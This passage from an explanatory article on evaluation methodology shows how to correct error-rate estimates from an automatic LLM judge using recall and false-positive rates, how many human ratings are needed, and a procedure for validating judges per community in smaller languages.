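Epidemiologists use the same formula to correct for medical tests that miss some cases. The table applies it to two communities, with invented numbers.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge flags (q) | 20% | 20% |
| Faulty answers that it catches (r) | 48% | 70% |
| Sound answers that it wrongly flags (f) | 5% | 5% |
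| True share of faulty answers (p) | 35% | 23% |

The model gives about 50% more faulty answers in community A than in community B, although the judge's totals make it appear to serve both equally well. A developer who evaluated the judge only in A and applied the result to B would overstate B's error rate by 12 points.

Differences of this size are realistic. In *JuICE*, Gemma's recall without guidance ranged from 0.20 for American answers to 0.44 for Bangladeshi answers in Bengali. Those figures count individual errors rather than whole answers, and the mix of errors differed between countries. A developer would still have to correct for the difference, whatever its cause. Each community therefore needs its own sample, even when it shares a language with another, because Bengali speakers in India and Bangladesh would object to different answers.

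The correction becomes unstable if the judge can barely tell faulty answers from sound ones. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty school programs written in Python. The judges recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. With r at 0.25 and f at 0.04, an error of one percentage point in q changes the estimate of p by almost five percentage points.

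The correction also does not change the judge's verdicts on individual answers. Suppose the model in community A wrote 10,000 answers. The judge flags 2,000, of which about 1,670 are faulty, and passes 8,000, of which about 1,810 are faulty. Even if people repaired every flagged answer, users would still see more than half of the faulty ones.

### How many answers people need to read

The precision of r depends on how many faulty answers the readers find, so even a large sample can be too small if errors are rare. The next table uses a measured recall of 0.48 and a 95% margin of error.

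| Faulty answers in the sample | Margin on recall | Answers to read if 35% are faulty | Answers to read if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.14 | about 140 | 500 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | about 290 | 1,000 |
| 200 | ±0.07 | about 570 | 2,000 |

With 100 faulty answers, the judge's true recall in community A could be from 0.38 to 0.58. The corrected error rate would then be between 28% and 45%, even if the developer knew f exactly.

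The readers' own verdicts are more precise than that. If they read 290 randomly chosen answers and find 35% faulty, the margin is only about 5 or 6 points. The correction formula is therefore a poor way to use a sample of the answers the developer wants to assess. It is more useful for later batches, when the developer has new verdicts from the judge but no new human ratings, provided that r and f haven't changed.

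For the original batch, it is better to combine the two sources:

p = (share flagged × share of flagged answers that are faulty) + (share passed × share of passed answers that are faulty)

The judge supplies the shares flagged and passed for all the answers, and the readers' sample supplies the other two figures. In community A, this gives 0.20 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.23, or about 35%.

How much human work this saves depends on the quality of the judge. If the judge catches 48% of faulty answers and has graded a very large number of answers, 300 human ratings combined with its grades in this way are about as precise as 400 without a judge. If it catches 90%, they are about as precise as 1,100.

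### A procedure for smaller languages

Many researchers don't check automatic judges against a sample of human ratings in the languages where they most need to. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reviewed 33 papers that used such judges. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or known answers in at least one language. But some did so only in English, including one group that built a judge for conversations in five languages. Another eight papers didn't report comparing the judge with human ratings or known answers, or testing its consistency. Three of those eight covered languages with few digital resources.

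The survey recommends testing the judge in every language where researchers use it, with human evaluation of at least a small subset and a confidence estimate for each language. It gives no sample size. Combined with the calculations above, its advice leads to a workable procedure:

1. Decide what counts as a faulty answer. In *JuICE*, human readers detected an average of 2.26 errors per answer, so counting every answer with any error would probably put most of them in the faulty group. They rated only 0.60 errors per answer as highly critical, and a count of answers with at least one of those would separate good models from bad ones better.
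2. Draw a random sample of answers for each community, including answers that the judge would pass. A pilot of about 50 gives a rough idea of how common errors are. The developer can then extend the sample until it has about 100 faulty answers, or accept and report a wider margin.
3. Have at least two local readers mark each answer without seeing the judge's verdict. They then check each other's marks, because one reader alone overlooks many errors.
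4. Run the judge on all the answers, compare its verdicts with the readers' on the sample, and estimate the error rate for each community.
5. Send other answers to people for repair. These should include the flagged ones and some that the judge passed but is likely to have misjudged, such as stories in which missing context would matter.

The developer must leave the answers from the last step out of the estimate or correct for how they were chosen. People will find more errors in flagged answers than in a random selection, so including them would make the model look worse than it is. Disagreement between two judges is another reason to have a person check an answer, but judges that agree can still be wrong, since they often miss the same errors.

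*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which studies whether models refuse harmful requests, is a recent example of a human check in each language. For each Indian language, a native speaker reviewed 320 of the automatic judge's labels. These labels came from only 16 prompts, each answered by four models under five conditions, so the judge's error on one prompt could be repeated in 20 labels. The reviewers also saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, which may have swayed them. Even a somewhat smaller sample would be stronger evidence if each response came from a different prompt and the reviewers labeled it without seeing the judge's label.

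The survey advises keeping a simple metric such as chrF alongside the judge when reference texts exist, because the metric can catch text in the wrong variety of a language. Bhat and colleagues recommend having human raters assess overall quality and using judges to look for specific types of error. This fits the Igbo study, where the judge assessed language quality well but cultural accuracy badly.

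The survey ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers. Adapted to cultural errors, it would have researchers report:

- the judge models, and the languages and communities in which they did and did not test them
- for each community, how many answers people read, how many were faulty, and r and f with their margins
- how they chose the readers, what they paid them, and what the readers knew about the language and subject
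- how often the readers disagreed, and how the researchers dealt with it

The figures go out of date when the developer changes the model or the judge. A new version of the model may make fewer language mistakes but just as many thick errors. The judge would then catch a smaller share of the faulty answers, and the old value of r would make the new version look better than it is. Bhat and colleagues recommend that developers who use judges in training monitor constantly for such drift, which requires local readers to mark a fresh random sample for each new version.
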